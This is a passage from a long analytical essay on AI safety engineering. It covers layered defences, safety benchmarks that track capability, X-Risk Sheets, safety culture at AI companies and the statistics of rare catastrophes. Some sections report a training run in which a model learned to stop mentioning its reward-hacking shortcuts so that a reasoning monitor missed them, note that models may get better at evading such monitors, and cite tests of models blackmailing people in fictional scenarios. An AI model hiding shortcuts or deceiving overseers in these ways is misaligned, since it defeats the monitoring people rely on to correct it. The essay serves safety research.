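A layer of defence can add failures of its own. In her example of the NASA aircraft, all the software faults in flight tests were in the code that managed its redundancy. Suppose a control program fails once in 1,000 flights. Two independent versions would fail together once in a million. If the code that manages them fails once in 10,000 flights, the system fails about that often, which is still better than a single program but a hundred times worse than one in a million. If that code fails once in 500 flights, the aircraft would be safer with a single program.

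One layer can also make another less effective without failing itself. Trainers often penalise a model for taking shortcuts to a high score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which trainers accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could reduce the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

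Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

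A monitor that read the reasoning and caught every openly discussed shortcut would have missed 11.2% of shortcuts at first and 36.4% later. If shortcuts also became 26% more common, the number it missed would have roughly quadrupled. Multiplying the monitor's failure rate before training by the penalty's failure rate would have given a badly wrong estimate, even though both layers worked as designed. This was one small run, not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. But it is a measured example of what Yudkowsky predicted about training a model against a detector, and Google gives it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

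Changes that have nothing to do with safety can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor. Better initial training and some design changes improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase the second. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it considers both measures imperfect.

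Greater capability could thus be a coupling factor, since it may both weaken monitors of written reasoning and make AI checkers' errors more alike. A company might not notice in time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

### Testing the layers together

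The most useful experiment would put the same dangerous cases through every layer separately and record which layers missed each one. Ordinary operating records lack this information because later layers never see the cases that the first one stops. The experiment needn't be large to expose a serious shared weakness. With 1,000 cases and three layers that each miss 10%, testers should expect one case to get past all three if the layers fail independently, and about twenty in the example with the 2% shared weakness.

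Confirming a very low joint failure rate takes far more work. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of cases get past every layer, testers would need to run about 3,000 cases without one getting through. For a limit of 0.001%, they would need about 300,000. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the company changed a layer or retrained the model, because the change might affect the other layers.

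The choice of test cases matters as much as the number. Developers have probably already adjusted their layers to stop well-known attacks, so testers should include new kinds that no layer was built to handle. For example, they could design an attack on a model's refusals and try it on the filter and the monitor. If it beats those layers more often than other attacks do, the layers probably share a weakness. To test the layers against an AI that conceals its goals, researchers could train models with a known bad goal and count how many layers miss each model, though such a model might be easier to catch than one that had developed the goal by itself.

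Tests won't include every common cause of failure that arises in real use, so the nuclear industry's database of such failures is worth copying. AI companies would need to report which layers missed a dangerous case, and why, even when another layer stopped it. Otherwise, a case that got past four of five layers would look like a success.

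## Can claims of diffuse effect be tested?

Bird Concept complained that almost any AI paper can claim to reduce existential risk indirectly. If that is true, such claims help people choose between projects only if some of them can turn out to be false.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a test for knowledge in language models that would help someone make weapons, and a way to remove it. Its X-Risk Sheet describes a long chain of diffuse effects in which removing the knowledge prevents some cyberattacks, which reduces economic and political turmoil, which makes war between great powers less likely, which lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. Each step is plausible, but if each passed on a tenth of the change, a 10% fall in cyberattacks would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.01%, and no record of events could confirm that.

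The sheet in *Representation Engineering* (2023) lists a harmful diffuse effect. Representation engineering might make people worry less about deceptive AI, which might lead companies or countries to race harder to build AI. If that effect were large enough, the technique would increase the risk even if it succeeded as a safety method.

### The safety-capabilities balance

As a safeguard, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose checking that a method improves safety by more than its gain in capability predicts, as in their example of anomaly detection. They call the gain in capability a "capabilities externality" and suggest measuring it with indicators of general ability, such as Atari scores.

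Hendrycks and Mazeika cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings that Dung and Mai examined, as one example of safety work that also advanced capabilities. Some researchers saw RLHF as a way to teach AI what people value. But developers were collecting preferences about tasks such as summarising text and writing code, where users prefer a smarter model. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested modelling more lasting values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

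OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released later in 2022, and the chatbot's success intensified competition between AI companies. Testing a model before and after RLHF could have revealed the gain in capability, but not the increase in competition. Hendrycks and Mazeika also discuss the objection that safety work might create false confidence and lead companies to release models too early. They advise researchers to guard against this, but measuring a model's safety and capability wouldn't detect such an effect.

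### Which safety benchmarks track capability

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the researchers who applied this idea to existing benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing* (which shares its title with Scholl's post), collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

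B is the table of standardised scores. PC₁, the first principal component, is the set of weights that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71% here. Ren and colleagues then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking these weights produce. A correlation of 100% means an identical order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%.

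| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting automated jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% |
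| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half the benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Instructions from a benchmark's creators don't reliably prevent this. One bias test, BBQ, has a version in which the text leaves the answer unclear and another in which the text supplies it. The second version tests reading comprehension and correlates with capability at 76.8%. Ren and colleagues complain that developers such as Google DeepMind still report it as a safety result.

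The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1%. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, its Brier score is

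(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

where lower is better. A model that claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. One that claims 99% and is right 95% of the time is overconfident but scores about 0.05, because the second term rewards accuracy.

The results also test the advice from 2022. Calibration was indeed separable from accuracy, given the right formula. Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended human values as the alternative to preferences, but moral knowledge tracked capability even more closely than the two measures of human preference did. Hendrycks helped create ETHICS, so the method can produce results unwelcome to its own proponents. The results for MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy, which test how models behave, were very different.

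Passing this test is weak evidence that a benchmark is good. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation doesn't guarantee quality, and a benchmark that assigned random scores would usually pass. WMDP passes because its correlation with capability is negative, but that correlation is about as strong as the positive one for ETHICS. Improvements on a benchmark that fails the test can still be real. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't fix, which is advice about where extra work is most useful.

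### Newer benchmarks

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to say something different, and counts a contradiction as a lie. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. This supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to treat honesty as a separate goal. However, a model that answers the neutral questions inconsistently can't be counted as lying. Larger models answer these questions more consistently, so more of their answers can be counted as lies, which may explain some of the apparent decline in honesty.

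*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69, better than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those models could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest of 18 on AgentHarm but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless.

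Wang and colleagues also found that correlations with capability depended heavily on which models they included. The correlation between general knowledge and recognising harmless records was 0.85 across their first nine models but 0.16 across twenty. In a test of whether models would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation was −0.16 across 40 models, though the data were too uncertain to rule out −0.44.

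Results near Ren and colleagues' 40% threshold warrant caution. With 26 models, a benchmark unrelated to capability would show a correlation above 40% or below −40% about one time in twenty by chance, and more often if models from the same company behave alike. The correlations around 80% are much too high to explain this way.

Some safety training seems to pass the balance test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

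### What happened to the X-Risk Sheets

At least seven papers published a sheet between June 2022 and March 2024, and Hendrycks co-wrote five of them. According to the announcement *neurips ml safety workshop 2022*, the workshop's organisers offered $50,000 in prizes for papers that adequately explained how they related to existential risk from AI.

The entries under diffuse effects tend to be ambitious. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), the paper whose sheet Bird Concept criticised, also claims that better decisions would make conflict less likely and so slow the use of AI as a weapon. The sheet doesn't specify how much forecasts would have to improve, or who would have to act on them.

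The answers about the balance with capabilities often rely on argument as well:

- *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), on predicting people's emotional responses to videos, calls a gain in general capabilities unlikely but admits that the task might lead to better video understanding.
- *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) reasons that it promotes safety because it tells people to consider society before improving capabilities.
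- *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that its authors intentionally removed every idea for improving capabilities. Readers can't check what they removed.

*HarmBench* (2024), a test of how well models refuse harmful requests, also has a sheet, and WMDP's seems to have been the last. Nobody appears to have explained why the practice faded. But four months after WMDP, Ren and colleagues found that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which safety work was separate from capabilities, which is a good reason to distrust the answers on these sheets. Similar arguments supported both jailbreak tests and an older kind of test for resistance to attack, but only scores on the older kind correlated with capability.

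*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), by several of the same researchers, has no sheet but still reports capability scores beside safety scores. The method trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when the model starts to produce something harmful. In one model, it cut the success rate of harmful requests translated into six languages from 34.1% to 7.3%, while the average score on six capability benchmarks stayed at 65.4. Adversarial training cut the success rate further, to 4.7%, but lowered the benchmark average to 61.2.

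One of those six capability benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which other researchers have used to measure safety. Without it, adversarial training lowers the average score by 0.8 points instead of 4.2. Most of the apparent loss of capability therefore depends on whether TruthfulQA measures capability or safety.

### Testing one link at a time

Safety engineers also study causes whose final effects are too rare to count. They can use leading indicators, which are warning signs measurable before an accident, such as overdue maintenance. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency reviews nuclear facilities' training, risk reporting and safety resources, and suggests that AI developers might have to score well on similar independent assessments. But an indicator is useful only if organisations with poor scores later have more trouble, which somebody has to check.

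Another approach is to compare accidents before and after a new regulation, preferably alongside similar companies that the regulation doesn't cover. Suppose serious incidents fall from 20 to 12 a year at the regulated companies and from 20 to 15 at the others. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the regulation prevented about three incidents a year, not eight. Incidents also have to be counted the same way throughout, because a rule that makes companies report more of them can make those companies look more dangerous.

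Culture is harder to test this way. Kroll and colleagues warn that the elements of a safety culture are "not deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". If they are right, a paper that encourages a practice found in safe organisations won't necessarily make companies safer.

AI researchers could still test the early links in a chain if they stated each effect's expected direction, size and timing in advance. For WMDP, they could randomly assign volunteers with little training to use either the original model or the altered one, and ask them to attack a practice network. If both groups did equally well, the claim about cyberattacks would fail, and the argument about war would fail with it. The experiment would have to cover the ways people actually get models. WMDP acknowledges that anyone who can download a model's weights can easily restore the missing knowledge.

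Researchers could test the harmful effect that *Representation Engineering* names by showing its results to a random half of a group of AI developers, then asking the whole group how worried they are about deception. This would measure the change in attitudes, but it would not show whether that change led to a race.

A paper that claims to make a safety feature cheaper could predict how many more companies will adopt it within two years than will adopt similar features whose cost hasn't changed. But there aren't many companies to count. Detecting a rise in adoption from 20% to 40% with 80% power would take about 80 companies in each group, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covered only twelve developers. Repeating that study's scoring of risk culture could show change over time, but the scores are based on published policies, which a company can improve without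 changing how it works. Researchers could instead study individual product releases, as long as they didn't treat several releases from one company as independent evidence.

None of these tests covers the last step, from fewer wars or more careful companies to a lower chance of extinction, so that step would still rest on argument. But the claimed route to safety depends on every step, so the failure of an early one would be enough to reject the route.

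An experiment could also help settle the disagreement between Bird Concept and Woodside over the sheets themselves. A conference could require sheets from a random half of the researchers planning to submit safety papers, early enough for them to change their projects. Reviewers who didn't know who had filled in a sheet could then judge the finished papers, with the sheets removed. If Bird Concept is right, the two groups' projects will be much the same, but the researchers who filled in sheets will make more exaggerated claims about safety. Woodside would expect their claims to be more specific and easier to challenge.

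## Does safety culture prevent disasters, and do AI developers have one?

Hendrycks and Mazeika's boldest claim about a diffuse factor concerns safety culture, which they describe as the attitudes and beliefs of a system's creators towards safety. They quote a judgement that it is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". If this is true of AI, the habits of a few companies could matter more than most technical safety research.

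The quotation comes from Leveson's slides for a 2020 workshop, "Introduction to STAMP", not from a study comparing causes of accidents. Her judgement deserves weight, since she has worked in system safety for 45 years, but she makes a more qualified claim in other slides. Leveson (2019), in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, lists culture as one of several social controls, alongside regulation, insurance, the courts and people's self-interest, without ranking them. Leveson (2025), in *Designing an Effective SMS* (a safety management system), describes three levels of culture: visible artefacts, rules and practices, and deep assumptions. She thinks that changing only the first two has little lasting effect, and that attempts to change a culture without changing the environment around it will fail.

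Slides for a system safety course on MIT OpenCourseWare list safety culture problems among the causes almost always present in accidents, along with operator error, bad management decisions, design flaws and weak regulation. But culture may be just as flawed in organisations that never have a disaster, so its presence on this list doesn't show that it is the most important cause. The same slides warn that looking for a single root cause gives people an illusion of control, and people can easily treat "bad culture" as that single cause.

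### Challenger

The main example in the AI literature is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside used it to show that an organisation with excellent scientists can have a disaster even without much competition. They noted that the space race had largely died down by then, and blamed a culture that put the pace of launches before safety.

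The space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had rubber seals that stiffened in the cold. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, and the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against flying at such low temperatures. NASA objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 study Kroll and colleagues cite, used the term "normalization of deviance" for the longer process behind this decision, in which the damage looked more acceptable each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals.

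NASA was under outside pressure before the *Challenger* disaster. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how the agency had to keep justifying the shuttle's cost to the rest of the government. More flights made it easier to get funding but left less time for maintenance and testing. The presidential commission on the accident also found that NASA had been under pressure to fly more often. If managers rush because next year's budget depends on it, persuading them to care more about safety doesn't remove their reason for rushing. An AI company that needs money from investors is in a similar position.

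Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside based their description of a good safety culture largely on high reliability organisations. In such a culture, leaders are committed to safety, everyone takes personal responsibility for it, and staff can raise concerns without fear of punishment. People question what they are told, think like an attacker, and study near misses for signs of failures nobody has seen before.

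Leveson would accept most of this list, but she disagrees about responsibility. She describes five types of culture that go with frequent accidents. In one of them, the "culture of risk acceptance", people believe that accidents are inevitable and that everyone should be responsible for safety. Hendrycks and his co-authors endorse both beliefs. Leveson's worry is that when everyone is responsible, the blame falls on the workforce, so she wants specific duties at every level of management. (Hendrycks and his co-authors also want it to be clear who is ultimately responsible for important decisions, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis.)

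Hendrycks and his co-authors want companies to make a positive case that a system is safe before training it. Leveson instead wants assessors to look for evidence that a design is unsafe, because companies can produce long arguments for safety that have little effect on the product. The two approaches are compatible if the people looking for flaws are independent of the people making the case.

In Hendrycks's textbook, a diagram of the Swiss cheese model shows safety culture as one slice among several, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But a company that ignores bad news will probably also be careless in its red teaming and leave alarms unanswered, so a bad culture makes holes in every slice. It would be more accurate to treat culture as a common cause of failure than as a separate layer.

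### Injuries and explosions

The term "safety culture" first appeared in a report on the 1986 Chernobyl accident, according to *How To Develop Your Organisation’s Safety Culture* (2014), an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers at first mainly blamed the operators. In 1992 they put much more weight on the reactor's design, including shutdown rods that could briefly increase its power. They still blamed poor safety culture, but now among the designers and regulators as well as the operators.

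James Reason, who devised the Swiss cheese model, joked that definitions of organisational culture must seem as precise as a cloud to engineers (Reason, 1997). Organisational culture had no standard definition, so he chose one that covers shared values and beliefs, and how they interact with an organisation's structures and controls. He thought organisations could acquire a safety culture through practical measures and collective learning.

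Researchers usually study safety climate, which is narrower than safety culture, by asking employees how seriously their organisation takes safety. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have generally found that accidents and injuries are less common where the climate is better. Those by Sharon Clarke (2006), Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) and Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) put the correlation for organisations or work groups at roughly −0.2 to −0.4. With a correlation of −0.3, about 60% of workplaces with a worse than average climate would also have a worse than average injury rate, compared with about 40% of those with a better climate. That difference is useful across thousands of workplaces, but climate only weakly predicts the injury rate at any particular one.

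Injuries may also affect safety climate. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. An employee who has just seen a colleague get hurt may well give the company a lower safety score.

The larger difficulty in applying these studies to AI is that they mostly count injuries to workers, such as falls, cuts and burns, because these happen often enough to analyse. A company can be good at preventing such injuries while a much bigger danger builds up, because gloves and handrails do nothing about hazards like the pressure in an oil well. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, where the injury rate had been improving. When the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11, executives were on board to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone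 off work.

An AI company could make the same mistake. It might steadily reduce the number of offensive answers its chatbot gives and take this as a sign of a good safety culture, while neglecting the security of its models or skipping tests for dangerous abilities.

Low injury figures can also result from underreporting. At a 2024 workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the organisational psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents. An AI company that paid bonuses for a year without safety incidents could discourage reporting in the same way.

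### Attitudes or power?

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey argued that people who talk about safety culture often reduce it to the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, usually those with the least authority. This hides conflicts of interest within the organisation and differences in decision-making power. She defends the view that culture emerges from how people work together, and that managers can't simply use it as a tool to prevent accidents.

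The *Challenger* disaster supports her argument. The engineers at Thiokol had the right attitude and said what they thought, but they couldn't stop the launch. So does Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's fictional story about "weak safety culture", in which an AI company's chief risk officer warns that a planned model could help hackers. The other executives disagree, and the outnumbered officer approves the plan. After losing a second argument, the officer resigns, and a non-disparagement agreement prevents any public criticism of the company. The replacement is more agreeable, and terrorists eventually use a model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. A veto for the risk officer would have helped, as would a different attitude among the executives.

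Their proposals do go beyond attitudes. They want internal auditors who report directly to the board, and they don't want the chief executive to decide alone whether to train or release a system. But they present these as general improvements to organisational safety, and don't say how much a company would gain from better attitudes if the same people kept the power to decide.

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, is a possible example for AI developers to follow. Leveson recommends its separation of powers. An independent technical authority decides which options are acceptable, and the manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among those. A third group checks compliance. At an AI company, a technical authority might decide that a model was fit for release to vetted users but not to the public, and the product team could then release it to them or wait.

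SUBSAFE is also some of the best evidence that an organisation can prevent rare disasters. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost a submarine about every three years for reasons other than combat. It created SUBSAFE after losing the *Thresher* in 1963, and over the next half-century it lost none of the submarines certified under the programme. At the old rate it would have lost about 17, so this was almost certainly not luck. But the Navy changed its designs, inspections, record-keeping and training as well as its division of powers, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from culture.

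### Aircraft carriers and space shuttles

Researchers have long disagreed about whether good organisation can prevent disasters in general. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, while researchers on high reliability organisations pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control as examples of such systems that have few accidents. Dulac and colleagues think both sides are wrong.

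Dulac and colleagues object first to the definition of high reliability. One high-reliability researcher proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't. A dangerous plant could arguably fail at any second, which gives it 86,400 chances to fail each day, so even a plant with a daily catastrophe would qualify. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for a given activity. By that measure, landing on aircraft carriers is relatively dangerous.

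Their main objection is that these organisations lack the features that worried Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how the sectors interact, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. The system is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, which supports Perrow's argument. The people who run high reliability organisations also know almost everything about their technology, which changes slowly. Aircraft carriers went through only a few major changes in nearly 75 years.

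The shuttle, by contrast, would never have launched if NASA had waited to understand everything. NASA had known for two decades that foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch, and still didn't fully understand why. The shuttle had just over 4,000 components in the most critical category, and NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force, each of which allowed flights to go ahead with a potential problem unresolved.

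It was also easier to put safety first on the carriers. Researchers studied them in peacetime, when the main purpose of flying was training and commanders could cancel flights in bad weather without losing much. Most organisations have some other purpose, and their leaders' statements about safety compete with more practical signals. Before the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, for example, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch deadline for the International Space Station.

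Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in a Michigan reactor came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material, separate parts that might interact, or add interlocks that make an unsafe action impossible, and many of these changes make a system simpler.

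The dispute is unsettled, partly because neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow's supporters can say of any safe system that its accident hasn't happened yet. Their opponents chose organisations with good records and looked for shared habits, without checking how many organisations with the same habits had disasters.

AI developers resemble NASA more than they resemble aircraft carriers. They don't fully understand why their models behave as they do, they release new ones every few months, and they exist to build and sell AI. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside draw on both sides of the debate. They accept that accidents will happen and want companies to stop them from becoming catastrophes, but concede that the habits of high reliability organisations won't be enough for AI. On Dulac and colleagues' analysis, the most useful feature of air traffic control to copy would be its slack. For instance,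 developers could wait longer between releases to leave time to find problems in one model before building the next.

### What outsiders know about AI companies

Nobody has published a survey of safety climate at the leading AI developers comparable to those in other industries. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people who worked on or taught complex AI systems, including the safety lead at a self-driving car company. They had contacted 37 people, mostly through personal connections, and suspected that some were reluctant to talk about known risks for legal reasons.

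Some interviewees described a helpful culture in which safety was part of everyone's job. Others said organisations avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could later hold them responsible. One systems engineer said colleagues withheld details from the safety team because they didn't think the team was technical enough. A designer was left out of hazard discussions because his job title didn't include "AI", and a consultant complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to keep newer employees happy.

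One company gave employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about happened. This rewards people for bringing bad news, but it pays nothing for the most useful warnings, those that lead somebody to prevent the failure.

The eight interviews from 2022 show why a company can have a safety team and formal procedures without much of a safety culture. They can't establish how common any of this was, and the interviewees came from several industries.

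More recent assessments cover AI developers but rely mostly on published information. In its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gave no company an overall grade higher than C+. It also found that OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. A published policy is useful to employees, but outsiders can't tell from it whether employees use the policy or what happens to those who do.

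At the National Academies' workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School named oppressive hierarchies, fear of looking incompetent, and fear of seeming negative among the things that stop people from speaking up. These barriers are hard to detect from outside because a company where nobody raises concerns can look just like one with nothing to worry about.

### Resignations and whistleblowers

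Employees who leave AI developers sometimes describe the safety culture they saw there. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

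Robinson's criticism is probably better evidence about culture than Coxon's warning, since someone who writes safety reports sees how a company handles bad news before a release. Coxon's warning combines a judgement about the company with one about the technology, and a person who expects AI to cause extinction might resign from even the most careful developer.

Resignations are hard to interpret without knowing how many people stayed, and why. If two people leave a company of several thousand, their colleagues might disagree with them, or might agree but hope to do more good from inside. Companies with no public resignations don't necessarily have a better safety culture, because they may never have hired people who would resign over safety, or may have discouraged them from talking. Open disagreement can even be a good sign. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at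 Anthropic, publicly estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at over 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. Few industries would let a senior employee say this, but a general warning is easier to tolerate than an objection to next week's release.

OpenAI's reply is easier to check than a claim about culture, because the company could publish a list of the releases it has delayed for safety reasons, showing how long each delay lasted and what changed as a result.

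On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies. If many did, the companies would lose people they need and might have to change, but they would also lose the people most likely to notice problems and object. The departures could even make a company's culture look better in a staff survey. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees thought its leaders ignored safety concerns, and half of those 200 left, the share of staff who thought so would fall from 20% to 11%, even though nothing about the leaders had changed.

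Whistleblower protection gives employees another choice besides resigning or keeping quiet. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a serious public danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Leveson similarly advises that people who report problems should be able to stay anonymous, be protected, and learn what happened next.

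The law's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a danger while working on something else might have to rely on more general laws. A ban on retaliation can also make employees less afraid of losing their jobs, but they may still keep quiet for fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues.

### Measuring culture at AI companies

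Counting disasters would take too long to show whether safety culture prevents them. Suppose a bad culture doubled a company's rate of disasters from one to two per thousand years. Researchers would need about 70 disasters to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and a dozen companies would take nearly 4,000 years to have that many. Researchers therefore need to measure more frequent outcomes that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, such as releases that go ahead before testers have finished checking for dangerous abilities, or serious security weaknesses that stay open after someone has reported them.

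They also need a measure of culture that companies can't improve by rewriting their policies. Aviation has some experience with such measures. *Safety Culture Assessment Continuous Improvement in Aviation*, from the US regulator, the FAA, combines several methods and covers questions such as whether decisions put safety first and whether the organisation responds fairly to people who raise concerns. For AI companies, an outside body could run anonymous surveys with the same questions everywhere, and include people who had left in the past year so that the results wouldn't improve just because critics had resigned. The surveys would have to be regular, since cultures change. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, models common flaws in safety culture as patterns of behaviour that develop over time, which a single survey would miss.

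A more direct test would be for assessors, with the board's permission, to insert 20 realistic but harmless warning signs into a company's work, such as a test result suggesting that a model could help make a weapon, and count how many reached someone with the authority to stop a release. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by putting fake weapons in luggage. If 16 of the 20 reached such a person at one company and six at another, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Counting real reports can't show this, because a high number might mean that a company has many problems or that its staff are good at reporting them. The assessors would have to tell employees in advance that such tests take place, or risk damaging the trust they were trying to measure.

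Researchers could then check whether teams with better scores later had fewer unfinished tests and unfixed weaknesses. About 85 teams would be enough to detect a correlation of −0.3, the middle of the range for workplace injuries, though researchers would need more if teams in the same company were very similar. They should also record which teams had the power to delay a release. If that power predicted the results better than people's attitudes did, Silbey's criticism would apply to AI companies too, and the companies should change who makes decisions before trying to change what employees believe.

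## Can a discipline that learns from accidents handle a loss that happens once?

Unfinished tests and unfixed security weaknesses are worth counting only if they are linked to disasters. Safety engineers in older industries could check for this kind of link because they had accidents to study. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights until the metal cracked from fatigue. The manufacturer had run its own fatigue tests on a fuselage that an earlier pressure test had accidentally strengthened, and nobody understood this mistake until after the fatal crashes.

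An existential catastrophe leaves nobody to investigate it. Bostrom concluded in a 2002 paper that trial and error can't work for such risks, because there is no chance to learn from the error. If he is right, safety engineers can't use these catastrophes as they normally use accidents, to measure how safe a system is and to find out what they overlooked.

### Thirty thousand quiet centuries

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p in every century. The chance of getting through n centuries without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than p, people would need enough quiet centuries to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives

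n ≈ 3 / p

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in a large number of independent trials, n, we can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/n. Confirming Hendrycks's target of 0.01% per century this way would take about 30,000 centuries without extinction, or three million years, roughly ten times as long as our species has existed. A single century without extinction would rule out only risks above 95%. Even these figures overstate what a clean record shows, because only survivors can count extinctions, and they will always count zero, however high the risk was.

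Software engineers have faced a milder version of the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered aircraft systems that should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even testing 1,000 copies at once would take more than a century to accumulate that many hours. They also showed that writing several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers can't confirm by testing that the versions fail independently.

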